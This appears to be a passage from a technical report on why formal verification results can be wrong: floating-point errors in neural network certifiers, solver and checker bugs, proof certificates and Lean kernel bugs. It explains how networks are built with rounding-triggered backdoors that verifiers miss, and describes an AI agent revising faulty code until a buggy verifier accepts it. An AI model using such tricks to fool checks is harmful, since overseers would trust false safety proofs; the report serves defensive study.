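### Errors by chance and errors by design

Serious accidents from rounding seem to be rare. *Embarrassments due to rounding error* summarizes the replies to a public request for examples. Its author received 64 messages within two days but was surprised by how few incidents they contained, and concluded that the problems rounding causes are negligible, with notable exceptions.

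*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compared accidental and deliberate errors in the same networks. The certifier in these experiments computed a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the network's scores can change with its input. It certified an image if the winning score led by more than L times the chosen radius. The certifier had a machine-checked proof and calculated with exact fractions, but the networks ran in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

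On three normally trained networks, Murray searched for changes to test images that would refute their certificates at the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found none. False certificates existed for specially chosen inputs, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

Murray then altered the network that recognizes handwritten digits by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and making the output layer subtract the effect. Over the real numbers, this makes almost no difference. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removed much of the fine detail before the subtraction. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. The search now refuted 24 of those certificates at the usual radius. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

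A verifier's results on ordinary models are therefore weak evidence of its reliability on a model from someone who benefits from a false certificate. Attacks on other neural network verifiers work the same way.

### Remedies and what they cost

Subtracting a small fixed margin from every radius isn't enough, because the size of the rounding error depends on the calculation. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers whose computed radius was wrong by up to about 1,000. In the most extreme case, that error was tiny relative to the true radius of around 3 × 10^16, but it would exceed any small fixed margin.

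Interval arithmetic calculates an error margin for each calculation. It replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound, and after each operation rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. For (2^53 + 1) + 1, it gives the interval from 2^53 to 2^53 + 4, which contains the true answer. When Jin and colleagues computed certified radii this way and used the lower bound, the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers fell to zero. But intervals widen during long calculations, partly because the method doesn't track which quantities are related. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1. The resulting interval is still correct, but it may be too wide to prove anything.

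Exact rational arithmetic stores numbers as fractions and never rounds, but the fractions can become very long. In Murray's comparison, calculating the constants exactly for one CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours. Murray's own method did the time-consuming multiplications in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and added a proven bound on their rounding error. It took 19.5 seconds, and its results agreed with the exact ones to within about 4 parts in 100 billion. Exact fractions in the certifier also don't remove rounding errors in the network, as the 24 false certificates show.

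Integer arithmetic is exact and does not depend on the order of operations, provided that no result is too large for its format. The overflow that led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 shows why someone has to check this. Integer arithmetic suits images because their pixel values are already whole numbers. For other inputs, Voráček and Hein suggest first rounding the input to a grid, then reducing the certified radius by the distance the input moved. With 3,072 values rounded to the nearest thousandth, the reduction is at most about 0.03.

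Murray gave a machine-checked proof in Rocq of how far rounding in the network itself can move the floating-point scores from the ideal ones. An image is now certified only if its winning score leads by L times the radius plus two error terms, one for the original image and one for any changed image within the radius. On the handwritten digits, this reduced the share of certified images only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, although extra measurements from a 64-bit run of the network brought it back to 32.95%. Running the networks themselves in 64-bit arithmetic removed the loss entirely, while in 16-bit arithmetic the method certified no images.

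In the gate example, such a proof could establish A3, the condition that the deployed network reaches the same verdicts as the ideal one, though the proof would have smaller conditions of its own. Murray's theorems are machine-checked, but the Python program that applies them is not. The theorems also assume that the processor rounds every operation in the standard way. Specialised AI hardware often combines several operations before rounding, and Murray's proof does not yet cover that.

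## Neural network verifiers and the networks actually deployed

Murray's certifier uses one number to bound how fast a whole network's scores can change, which makes it quick to run but sometimes far too cautious. Most neural network verifiers instead analyse a network unit by unit around one input. They try to prove that no input within a distance r of it changes the network's answer, where distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel. Such a proof covers every image in that region and no others, so the engineers in the gate example would need one proof for each attack in their catalogue.

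### How a verifier works

Many of the networks in this field alternate weighted sums with the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them. The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier might have to prove that the output stays below 1.5.

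Bound propagation carries bounds through the network one layer at a time. With plain intervals, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose. Intervals don't record that the two units are never large together. Linear bounds preserve this information by keeping x in the formula. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, so the output is at most 1.

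Mixed-integer programming describes each ReLU exactly, using an extra variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For h = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the constraints are h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ a and h ≤ x + 1 − a. They force h = x when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. An optimisation program then searches for the largest possible output.

Branch and bound splits a problem that is too hard to bound in one piece. If the verifier treats x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately, one hidden unit is 0 in each half, and the verifier can show with plain intervals that the output is at most 1. But each split can double the number of pieces, and a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off. Most leading verifiers combine layer-by-layer bounds with branch and bound, according to Tsao and Talbot in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*.

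A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier, such as one that only propagates bounds, may also return "unknown". In practice, complete verifiers sometimes run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of α,β-CROWN, the winner of this annual competition, on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it left 5% of all questions unanswered, and 14% of those about the hardest network.

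### Two early attacks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They trained the networks to be robust and left them unaltered during the attack. They took an image that MIPVerify had verified as robust and darkened it until it only just passed. They then used the verifier to find the image in the permitted region that came closest to changing the network's classification. They made random changes of at most 2 × 10^-7 to patches of that image, hoping that rounding would change the classification.

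They tried this on 64 images, half handwritten digits and half from CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch. Of the 320 attempts, 82 produced an image that refuted MIPVerify's claim. The fastest and least accurate method accounted for 32 of the 82.

These are real contradictions, but they concern images that the attackers had altered to only just pass the verifier. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digits and none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds left a margin. That margin gave no protection once Jia and Rinard could choose the weights. They built a network in which one score came from a unit that should never switch on and the other was fixed at 10^-7. CROWN certified the network as robust, but rounding could lift the first score above the second, and the attack worked with all five computing methods.

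In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed a network with a backdoor hidden from the verifier MIPVerify. A trigger in the input changed the network's answer even though MIPVerify had found the network robust. They argued that such attacks can make a network's actual behaviour differ by any amount from the behaviour the verifier models.

In a simplified example, a network takes the brightness p of one pixel, from 0 to 1, and computes c = (2^53 × p + 1) − 2^53 × p. In exact arithmetic, c is always 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, a fully white pixel (p = 1) gives 2^53 + 1, which rounds to 2^53, so c is 0. If the network then adds 1,000 × (1 − c) to the score of a wrong answer, a verifier that cancels the two large terms computes this addition as 0, but when the network runs, a white pixel adds 1,000 to the score and changes the answer.

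As a simple defence against their own attack, Zombori and colleagues proposed changing the weights very slightly. If one of the two large weights in the example changes by a billionth of its value, the two no longer cancel, and a term of about 9 million × p appears in the verifier's calculation. The researchers expected other numerical attacks to get around this defence.

The tools have changed since then, but many still make the same assumption. MIPVerify was not among the 13 entries in the 2026 competition, but five of the entries (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV) are on Murray's list of verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations.

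### Theoretical and practical soundness

Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding interval bounds outward. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does this, and its developers promise floating-point soundness when it runs on an ordinary processor. Outward rounding gives theoretical soundness, meaning that the bounds contain the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argued in 2025 that this does not imply practical soundness, which requires the bounds to contain whatever the deployed machine computes.

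A verifier's interval can miss the deployed network's output because the machine may add the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a unit adds 2^53, 1 and −2^53. The ideal sum is 1. A verifier that first adds 2^53 and −2^53 gets 0, then 1. Neither step needs rounding, so even with outward rounding its interval runs from 1 to 1. This interval is theoretically sound because it contains the ideal sum, but a machine that adds from left to right gets 0, which lies outside it.

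An attacker can use this difference to trigger a backdoor. Murray describes the backdoors of Szász and colleagues as triggered by the execution environment itself, such as its order of addition or its precision. In the simplified network above, the attacker would replace the pixel p with the constant 1, so that c depends only on how the machine adds. To detect precision, the network could compute (2^24 + 1) − 2^24, which is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. An inspector who tested the network on a workstation using 64-bit arithmetic would find nothing wrong with any input, but the network would misbehave on every input on a device using 32-bit arithmetic. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable to attacks of this kind.

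Engineers often don't know the order in which their machines add numbers. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural network computations that someone else has run, notes that the outputs of deployed systems vary with the order of additions, how software merges operations, and scheduling. Engineers can make every run identical, but this slows the computation and takes engineering effort. The competition has to settle disputed counterexamples by running the network in one fixed software environment, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case might come out differently in another.

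A verifier can't try every order of addition. There are 3 ways to add three numbers in pairs and 34,459,425 ways to add ten, and one unit in an image classifier may add thousands of numbers. Szász and colleagues argued that practical soundness is therefore much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

A bound that covers all orders of summation takes little compute, but it can be wide. For n products it is about n × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2^-53 in 64-bit arithmetic. In the example the bound is about 6, so the verifier would place the sum between −5 and 7. That range includes the 0 that the machine computes, but it is too wide for the verifier to approve the network, which is the right outcome for an attacker's network. For a network that has not been tampered with, the bound is usually much tighter, but it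 still uses up part of the margin, so the verifier certifies fewer inputs or has to split the problem further.

### Bugs that have nothing to do with rounding

An ordinary programming mistake can also make a verifier wrong. Competitions catch such mistakes when one tool reports a proof and another finds a counterexample, but a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this by planting counterexamples. They trained small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else nearby. They then attacked each network using methods that included a search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and kept only the planted points that the attacks missed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They also included inputs without planted counterexamples, so developers could not assume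 that every claimed proof would be false.

The benchmark revealed errors in three well-known verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each in one of its two modes, wrongly reported proofs of robustness in all ten cases with hidden counterexamples from two networks that used average pooling. Average pooling replaces small patches of an image with their averages. A 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported robustness in 29 of 30 cases from three other networks. A fourth verifier, PyRAT, made no such errors.

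α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they share a library, auto_LiRPA. It assumed that the pooling window always moves by exactly its own width, and it gave no warning when this was untrue. If the two tools had been the only ones in a competition, their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The developers have since fixed the library. Marabou's developers suspected the way their program used an outside optimiser, but Zhou and colleagues report that nobody had found the exact cause.

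The competition later adopted the benchmark. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) stated openly in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that every instance in the benchmark had a counterexample. The benchmark can still reveal an honest mistake, but a dishonest developer could program a tool never to claim a proof on it.

A low error count in a competition is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox, a 2026 entry, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling the network at many points. Its developers call its robustness claims "high-confidence but unsound". It made 204 such claims in the main track, yet the organisers recorded only two incorrect results for it. High counts can mislead too, because missing or malformed counterexamples also count as errors. Agate's 955 errors came partly from a last-minute bug in the code that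 wrote its counterexamples.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, which means only that nobody produced a valid counterexample to any of its claims. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Two developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. AI has made it much easier to write a second, separate verifier for cross-checking.

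### Repairs

Murray's certifier uses a bound that covers every order of addition. The proof for all orders is on paper, while the machine-checked proof covers one fixed order. The tool certified nothing at the usual radii on the networks that Murray had altered to produce false certificates.

The large loss on CIFAR-10 was due more to the task than to the network's size. For a network of the same design that classified handwritten characters, the share of images certified fell by only 1.2 percentage points. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, which was 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the characters.

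ERAN, an older verifier, also covers rounding in the deployed network. It adds an allowance for every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound from layer to layer, which can leave it unable to verify almost any images. In its standard 32-bit mode, it verified 90% of the handwritten digits but at most 0.02% of the images for four other networks. On those four, Murray's certifier verified between 28% and 79%, counting only images that the network classified correctly. The two tools measure distance differently, and ERAN's task was easier because its regions were smaller.

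Bit-exact verification removes the gap between the verified network and the deployed one by modelling every rounding step the machine performs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino et al., 2025) translates networks into ordinary program code and uses general software verifiers to check it. Its largest network has 170,000 parameters, and Murray notes that the verifiers solve few of the problems.

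Quantized networks are easier to model exactly because they compute with integers. Mistry, Saha and Biswas describe the bit-level behaviour of such a network as a mixed-integer program in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. Jia and Rinard had suggested a similar remedy for networks that still use floating-point hardware. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the machine's error is below 0.005, rounding to the nearest hundredth recovers the exact result, regardless of the machine or the order of operations. However, developers have to train the network for this format, and fewer researchers have worked on training robust networks of this kind.

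Other repairs deal with bugs in the verifier. A proof-producing verifier outputs a record of its reasoning for a separate program to check. For a ReLU network, the record can list the splits and, for each piece, a combination of inequalities that leads to a contradiction. In the tiny network, the output on the piece x ≥ 0 equals x, which is at most 1. If the output were also at least 1.5, subtracting the two inequalities would give 0 ≥ 0.5, a contradiction. A checker needs little more than exact addition and multiplication, so it can be much smaller than the verifier. But the record has to cover every piece, and a hard problem can have an enormous number of them. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs for robustness claims a longer-term goal for the competition.

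A third approach is to prove the certifier correct. Tobler and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, using Dafny, the language Moon and Varshney used for their containment proof. The proof covers the program's code, so it rules out mistakes like the one in auto_LiRPA. But it applies to the ideal network, which computes in exact arithmetic, and this is why the certifier approved Murray's altered networks. Its developers had warned that some floating-point problems remained. A checkable proof of robustness has the same limitation if its inequalities describe exact arithmetic.

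With any of these methods, engineers still need to specify the deployed system. Jia and Rinard recommended documenting which implementations each sound verifier's results cover. In the gate example, condition A3 should therefore name the number format, the software version and the hardware, and the engineers should recheck the condition whenever any of these changes. If they bought the network from a supplier they don't trust, they also need a bound on its rounding error before they can rely on the certificate.

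### How far this is from frontier models

The methods with the strongest guarantees have worked only on small networks:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz certification over the real numbers | Ideal network | Billions of parameters |
| α,β-CROWN | Ideal network | 138 million |
| Tobler and colleagues | Ideal network, with a proof of the certifier's code | Under 5 million |
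| Murray | 32-bit network | About 4 million |
| Manino and colleagues | Network as program code, with all its rounding | 170,000 |

Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition and more than 200,000 times as many as Murray's.

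Faster computers alone would not close this gap. Murray's bound becomes useless when the number of inputs to a layer times the unit roundoff u reaches 1. In 16-bit arithmetic u is 2^-11, so the limit is 2,048 inputs. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network already has 3,072, and large language models have wider layers and usually run in 16 bits or fewer. The hardware that runs these models often adds up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses much less accuracy. Murray suggests modelling this as a next step.

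It is also unclear what a verifier should prove about a language model. A small change to every pixel leaves a picture looking the same, but there is no equally simple rule for which changes to a sentence preserve its meaning. The competition's safeNLP benchmark is a typical compromise. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier has to prove that the small network gives the same answer for every list in a box around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. The verifier doesn't analyse the language model, so the list for a new rewording could fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

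## Bugs in automated solvers, and certificates that expose them

Neural network verifiers are specialised solvers. The gate program is ordinary code, and its engineers used a general-purpose solver to prove that it acts on its two checks. Condition A2 was that every "unsatisfiable" answer the proof relies on was correct. Researchers have found hundreds of bugs that make such solvers give wrong answers, but many solvers can output a certificate that lets a much simpler program check the answer.

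### From a program to a query

Suppose the gate has separate code for urgent and ordinary commands, and both parts are supposed to check the signature. To prove that they do, a verification tool turns the code into constraints and adds the opposite of the property. Let e mean that the gate carries out the command, u that the command is urgent, and s that its signature is valid. The query then consists of four clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must be true:

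1. not e, or not u, or s (the urgent code requires a valid signature)
2. not e, or u, or s (the ordinary code requires one too)
3. e (the gate carries out the command)
4. not s (the signature is invalid)

Clauses 3 and 4 describe a violation by making e true and s false. Clause 1 then requires u to be false and clause 2 requires it to be true, so no values satisfy all four clauses. The right answer is "unsatisfiable", which means the gate has the property.

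If the programmer forgot the check in the urgent code, clause 1 disappears and the formula becomes satisfiable, with e and u true and s false. These values describe the bug, in which the gate carries out an unsigned urgent command. If the solver wrongly returned "unsatisfiable", the engineers would have a false proof of safety.

*Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) points out that a wrong "satisfiable" is easier to catch than a wrong "unsatisfiable". A solver that answers "satisfiable" normally also gives values that are supposed to satisfy the formula, so anyone can plug them in and check, while a bare "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to inspect. A wrong "satisfiable" wastes the engineers' time, but it doesn't persuade them that an unsafe program is safe.

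Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, accepts a function only if the SMT solver Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query about it. Real programs need many queries; *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes one with 1,145 functions that required 1,394. One wrong "unsatisfiable" result could be enough for Verus to accept a faulty function.

### Searching for wrong answers

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The difficulty in fuzzing a solver is knowing the right answer to each input.

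One way to find bugs in a solver is to test it on formulas whose answer is known. STORM, a tool by Mansur and colleagues, takes an existing formula, assigns values to its variables and works out which parts are true. It then combines the parts into new formulas, negating any that come out false, so the same values satisfy every new formula. If a solver answers "unsatisfiable", it has a bug. STORM found 29 such bugs in three of the seven mature solvers it tested. One of them, in a simplification routine of Z3, appeared with only three constraints: "not B", "not (not A and B)" and "A". They are all true if A is true and B is false. The bug did not appear when the researchers simplified the constraints to "not B and A".

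*Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024) describes a fuzzer that fuses two formulas into one. For example, "x > 0 and x > 1" and "y < 0 and y < 1" are both satisfiable. The fuzzer introduces z = x + y, then replaces one x with z − y and one y with z − x. The result, "x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1", must still be satisfiable, but the solver can no longer treat x and y separately.

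Fuzzers can also compare several solvers' answers to the same formula, much as the neural network competition does with verifiers. This works for formulas whose answer nobody knows, but it misses errors that the solvers share, and it can't test a feature that only one solver has. Kim, So and Oh, in *DIVER*, could test such features because they changed formulas at random and kept only those that a known solution still satisfied. They found 25 new bugs in three solvers, although developers had already fixed hundreds that earlier fuzzers had found. The developers confirmed nine of the 25 as soundness bugs.

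In early 2019, the two most popular SMT solvers, Z3 and CVC4 (now cvc5), were widely trusted and had very few known soundness bugs. Over the next five years, Winterer's campaign found 1,825 unique bugs in them, of which developers fixed 1,333. Of the 1,825 bugs, 483 were soundness bugs, with 395 in Z3 and 88 in CVC4 and cvc5, and 286 of the soundness bugs occurred in the solvers' default modes.

Language models have since made it easier to test new features. When they write test formulas directly, about half are invalid. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) instead has a model read the solvers' documentation once and write small programs that generate pieces of formulas. A fuzzer then inserts these pieces into existing formulas and compares the solvers' answers. It found 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, and developers confirmed 43 of them. In 2026, a fuzzing service that tests the two solvers as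 their code changes found 42 bugs in 90 days, including 12 soundness bugs.

### What the counts mean for a real proof

These totals depend on how hard people searched for bugs, and nobody knows how many correct answers the solvers gave users in the same period. The totals therefore do not show how likely a particular proof is to be wrong. Z3's higher count may partly reflect more testing or more features. Winterer's methods also catch wrong "satisfiable" answers, so some of the 483 bugs probably could not have produced a false proof.

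Many bugs are also triggered only by formulas that a given verification tool never generates. Philipp reported in November 2026 that Z3, in its default configuration, returned "unsatisfiable" for three constraints on a finite set B: B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}, B contains 0, and the union of B with itself has four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies all three. But Verus never sends Z3 queries about finite sets of this kind, so the bug could not affect its proofs.

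Philipp gathered more direct evidence by checking every "unsatisfiable" answer that Z3 gave Verus for 20 Rust packages. All 3,726 were correct. If these were a random sample of real queries, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,240 such answers are wrong. That limit is too weak for a large program, since the program with 1,394 queries could still receive about one wrong answer on average. The sample also wasn't random. It consisted of Philipp's own checkers and some example programs.

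A false proof requires both a real fault in the program, which makes "satisfiable" the right answer, and a solver error on that query. If the program is correct, a solver bug can at most reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The risk of a false proof is therefore probably small for engineers who have already tested their code carefully.

A solver bug is more likely to produce a false proof if an AI agent keeps changing a program until the verifier accepts it. Suppose a solver wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" to one in 100,000 queries that come from faulty programs. An engineer who submits one faulty program with one such query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a false proof. An agent that tries 10,000 faulty versions, each with one query, has a chance of almost 10% if the errors are independent. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to exploit the bug, because it stops at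 the first version that passes.

### The finite-field bug in cvc5

A zero-knowledge program lets someone prove a claim about secret data without revealing the data. Developers translate the program into a circuit, which is a system of polynomial equations over a finite field. For example, the equation b × (b − 1) = 0 forces b to be 0 or 1. If a developer leaves this equation out, a dishonest prover may be able to use another value. Verification tools such as Picus and NAVe look for mistakes in these circuits and use the solver cvc5 to solve the equations.

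TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* explains how cvc5 misapplied the rule that n bits, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on, can't add up to 2^n or more. For example, two bits can add up to at most 1 + 2 = 3, so equations that require them to add up to 4 have no solution. But the code applied this rule before checking that the values were bits. When TBTL gave cvc5 the equation 2x + y = 4, with no restriction on x or y, it answered "unsatisfiable", although x = 2 and y = 0 is a solution.

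The bug could therefore hide a real mistake. If a developer had left out the equations that restrict some values to 0 and 1, cvc5 could solve the problem as if they were there. TBTL's team found the bug while testing their own tool, NAVe, and fixed it by moving six lines of code. The cvc5 developers merged the fix on 27 February 2026. cvc5's release notes class finite fields as experimental. Since version 1.2.1, an option for cautious users has disabled the feature, which is otherwise on by default.

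TBTL warned that a flawed circuit could have passed verification, but it did not identify any circuit that had, or any published result that had to be withdrawn. This is only mildly reassuring, because a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer looks the same as a correct one. A team that kept no certificates would have to rerun its old queries on the repaired solver to learn whether the bug had affected its results.

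### How a SAT certificate works

A SAT solver works by deriving new clauses from the old ones until it reaches a contradiction. Its certificate lists the derived clauses in order. LRAT is a common format for this. If e, u and s have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and a minus sign means "not", an LRAT certificate for the gate's formula can consist of two lines:

- `5 -1 3 0 1 2 0`
- `6 0 3 5 4 0`

The first line adds clause 5, "not e, or s". The zero after it ends the clause, and the next two numbers are hints that identify the clauses that justify it. To check the line, a program assumes that clause 5 is false, so e is true and s is false. Clause 1 then requires u to be false, which makes every part of clause 2 false. This is a contradiction, so clause 5 follows from clauses 1 and 2.

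The second line adds clause 6, the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can never be true. It follows because clause 3 makes e true, clause 5 then makes s true, and this contradicts clause 4. A formula from which the empty clause follows has no solution.

The solver may need days to find which clauses to derive, but the checker only has to follow the hints. An older format, DRAT, lists the clauses without hints, which makes certificates easier for solvers to write but means the checker has to search for the clauses that justify each line.

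Both DRAT and LRAT certificates can delete clauses that the solver no longer needs, which saves memory. This is safe because removing a constraint can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Both can also add certain clauses that don't follow from the formula but can't remove its last solution. For example, the solver may introduce a new letter t as an abbreviation for "e and u". Any solution of the old formula also satisfies the clauses that define t, once t has the matching value.

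*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking an LRAT certificate can be faster than solving the problem. But the files can be enormous. Szeider (2026) processed 174 terabytes of certificates for a single geometry problem about empty hexagons in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*. An earlier proof about Pythagorean triples took almost 200 terabytes in the DRAT format. Researchers often don't keep such files, so a sceptic has to repeat the whole computation. Szeider's tool avoids storing the certificate by checking it while the solver is still writing it, and turns the result into a Lean theorem. On a 276-megabyte certificate, the tool used about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker Szeider tested.

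Some certificates leave steps for the user to justify. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), a computer search in combinatorics, uses an extension of DRAT with "trusted additions" for clauses that the researchers' program injects during the search and the solver does not deduce itself.

Checkers have bugs too. Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used DRAT checker, read numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it parsed −010 as −8. One test formula required variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, which is easy to satisfy, but the file wrote the second condition as −010. drat-trim therefore read the formula as requiring variable 8 to be both true and false, and accepted a one-line proof that it had no solution. A related program, lrat-check, accepted an empty clause with no hints.

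Engineers can avoid such errors by proving the checker correct, which is realistic because a checker is much simpler than a solver. Philipp had AI agents write two LRAT checkers, one in Isabelle and a faster one in Rust, verified with Verus. With one thread, the Rust version checked large certificates as fast as a leading unverified checker, and with eight it took 38% of that checker's time.

### Why SMT certificates are harder

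An SMT solver replaces statements about numbers or other data with letters and passes the result to a SAT solver. Suppose p stands for "amount > 1,000" and q for "amount < 500". The SAT solver treats p and q as unrelated, so the SMT solver's arithmetic part has to supply the clause "not p, or not q". *Proofs in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* explains that every such clause needs its own justification. Here the certificate can justify the clause by adding the two inequalities, which gives the false statement 500 > 1,000.

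A certificate needs different proof rules for arithmetic, text strings and arrays. It must also justify the simplifications the solver makes to the formula before it starts solving. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 662 rules in cvc5's proof format, of which its checker supported about 200. When a solver cannot justify a step, it may leave a hole in the certificate, and the answer still depends on the solver being right about that step. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), a coding agent built a solver nearly as capable as Z3 and cvc5 on one kind of problem, but producing valid proofs was the hardest part and required significant human guidance.

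Mohamed and colleagues tested 24,817 unsatisfiable problems from a solver competition, of kinds that their checker, Lean-SMT, supports. With a limit of 20 minutes per problem, cvc5 produced proofs for about 21,500. Ethos, a fast but unverified checker, accepted 18,018 proofs without holes, or 73% of all the problems. Lean-SMT, which relies on Lean's small kernel, accepted 14,099, or 57%. Coverage has improved since then, and cvc5's developers expect complete proofs for every feature its safe mode allows from version 1.3.0 onward.

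For some uses, complete coverage is already possible. Philipp's agents extended Z3 to write certificates, and verified checkers accepted them for 3,710 of the 3,726 Verus queries. The other 16 treated numbers as strings of bits, so the agents' tools translated them into SAT problems, and a SAT solver produced LRAT certificates that a verified checker accepted. But the agents designed Z3's certificate format for this code, and it doesn't cover some other features, such as text strings. Checking everything took 1,345 seconds on a laptop, compared with 1,405 seconds for the original verification. Checking time relative to verification time varied widely between programs, and for one of them verification took 75 seconds and checking took 545.

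### What a certificate leaves open

If the gate's engineers check a certificate for every query, A2 depends on the checker instead of the solver. But a certificate shows only that a formula has no solution, and the formula may not be the one the engineers meant.

Philipp found that Sundance, a new SMT solver, could produce a valid proof about the wrong formula. Input files for SMT solvers can add a constraint temporarily and remove it later. Sundance ignored the removals, so it could answer "unsatisfiable" because of a constraint that no longer applied. A verified checker accepted the proof. To prevent this, the checker has to read the original input itself. Even then, the solver and the input may use slightly different definitions. According to cvc5's *Proof format*, cvc5 proofs treat some operators differently from the standard input language.

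The translation from program to formula can also be wrong. If a bug in the translator added clause 1 even though the gate's urgent code lacked the signature check, the certificate would be valid but the gate would still carry out unsigned commands.

Philipp checked the last stage of Verus's translation for each of the 3,726 queries, but the earlier stages, which start from the Rust code, are still assumed to be correct. The version of Verus that Philipp used has three known bugs in those earlier stages, and each lets an ordinary program "prove" a false statement. Z3 answers the resulting query correctly, so no certificate can reveal the error.

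For mathematical problems, Szeider recommends writing the translation in Lean and proving that the original statement is true if the formula has no solution. A wrong translation then makes the proof fail. Doing the same for Verus would require a precise mathematical definition of what programs in its source language mean.

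## Bugs in proof assistants under search by AI

Engineers who prove a checker or a translation correct have to trust a proof assistant instead of the solver. For years the proof assistant seemed much safer to trust, because people rarely found bugs in the kernels of proof assistants. In 2026, people began using AI to search for these bugs.

### Why one bad proof is enough

Most of the code in a proof assistant doesn't need to be correct. In Lean, users write fairly short commands, and a program called the elaborator expands them into a proof term, which spells out every step in the kernel's basic language. If the elaborator produces a bad term, the kernel should reject it. Users also don't need to trust metaprograms, which they can write to build terms automatically while Lean processes a file.

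If the kernel accepts a proof of 0 = 1, then every statement can be proved. For example, "0 = 1 or the gate is safe" becomes a theorem, since an "or" statement needs only one true side. The kernel also accepts the ordinary proof that 0 is not 1, which rules out the first side and leaves "the gate is safe". The argument uses no facts about the gate, so it also works for "the gate is not safe". People who test a kernel try to prove False, a standard statement in proof assistants that should have no proof.

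*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its whole release history. Rocq, then called Coq, occasionally had such bugs because many features of its kernel interact. Lean 4 added features to the kernel to make it faster, and these introduced some soundness bugs.

### The searches of 2026

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes of 10 August, lists five soundness bugs, including one that Patrick Hulin found in Lean's official kernel in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three of the bugs did not affect people who checked proofs with Comparator, a tool for proofs from untrusted sources. The other two affected Comparator users unless they also ran a second checker such as nanoda, an independent program written in Rust. Several of the fixes followed a search by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used an AI specialised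 in cybersecurity.

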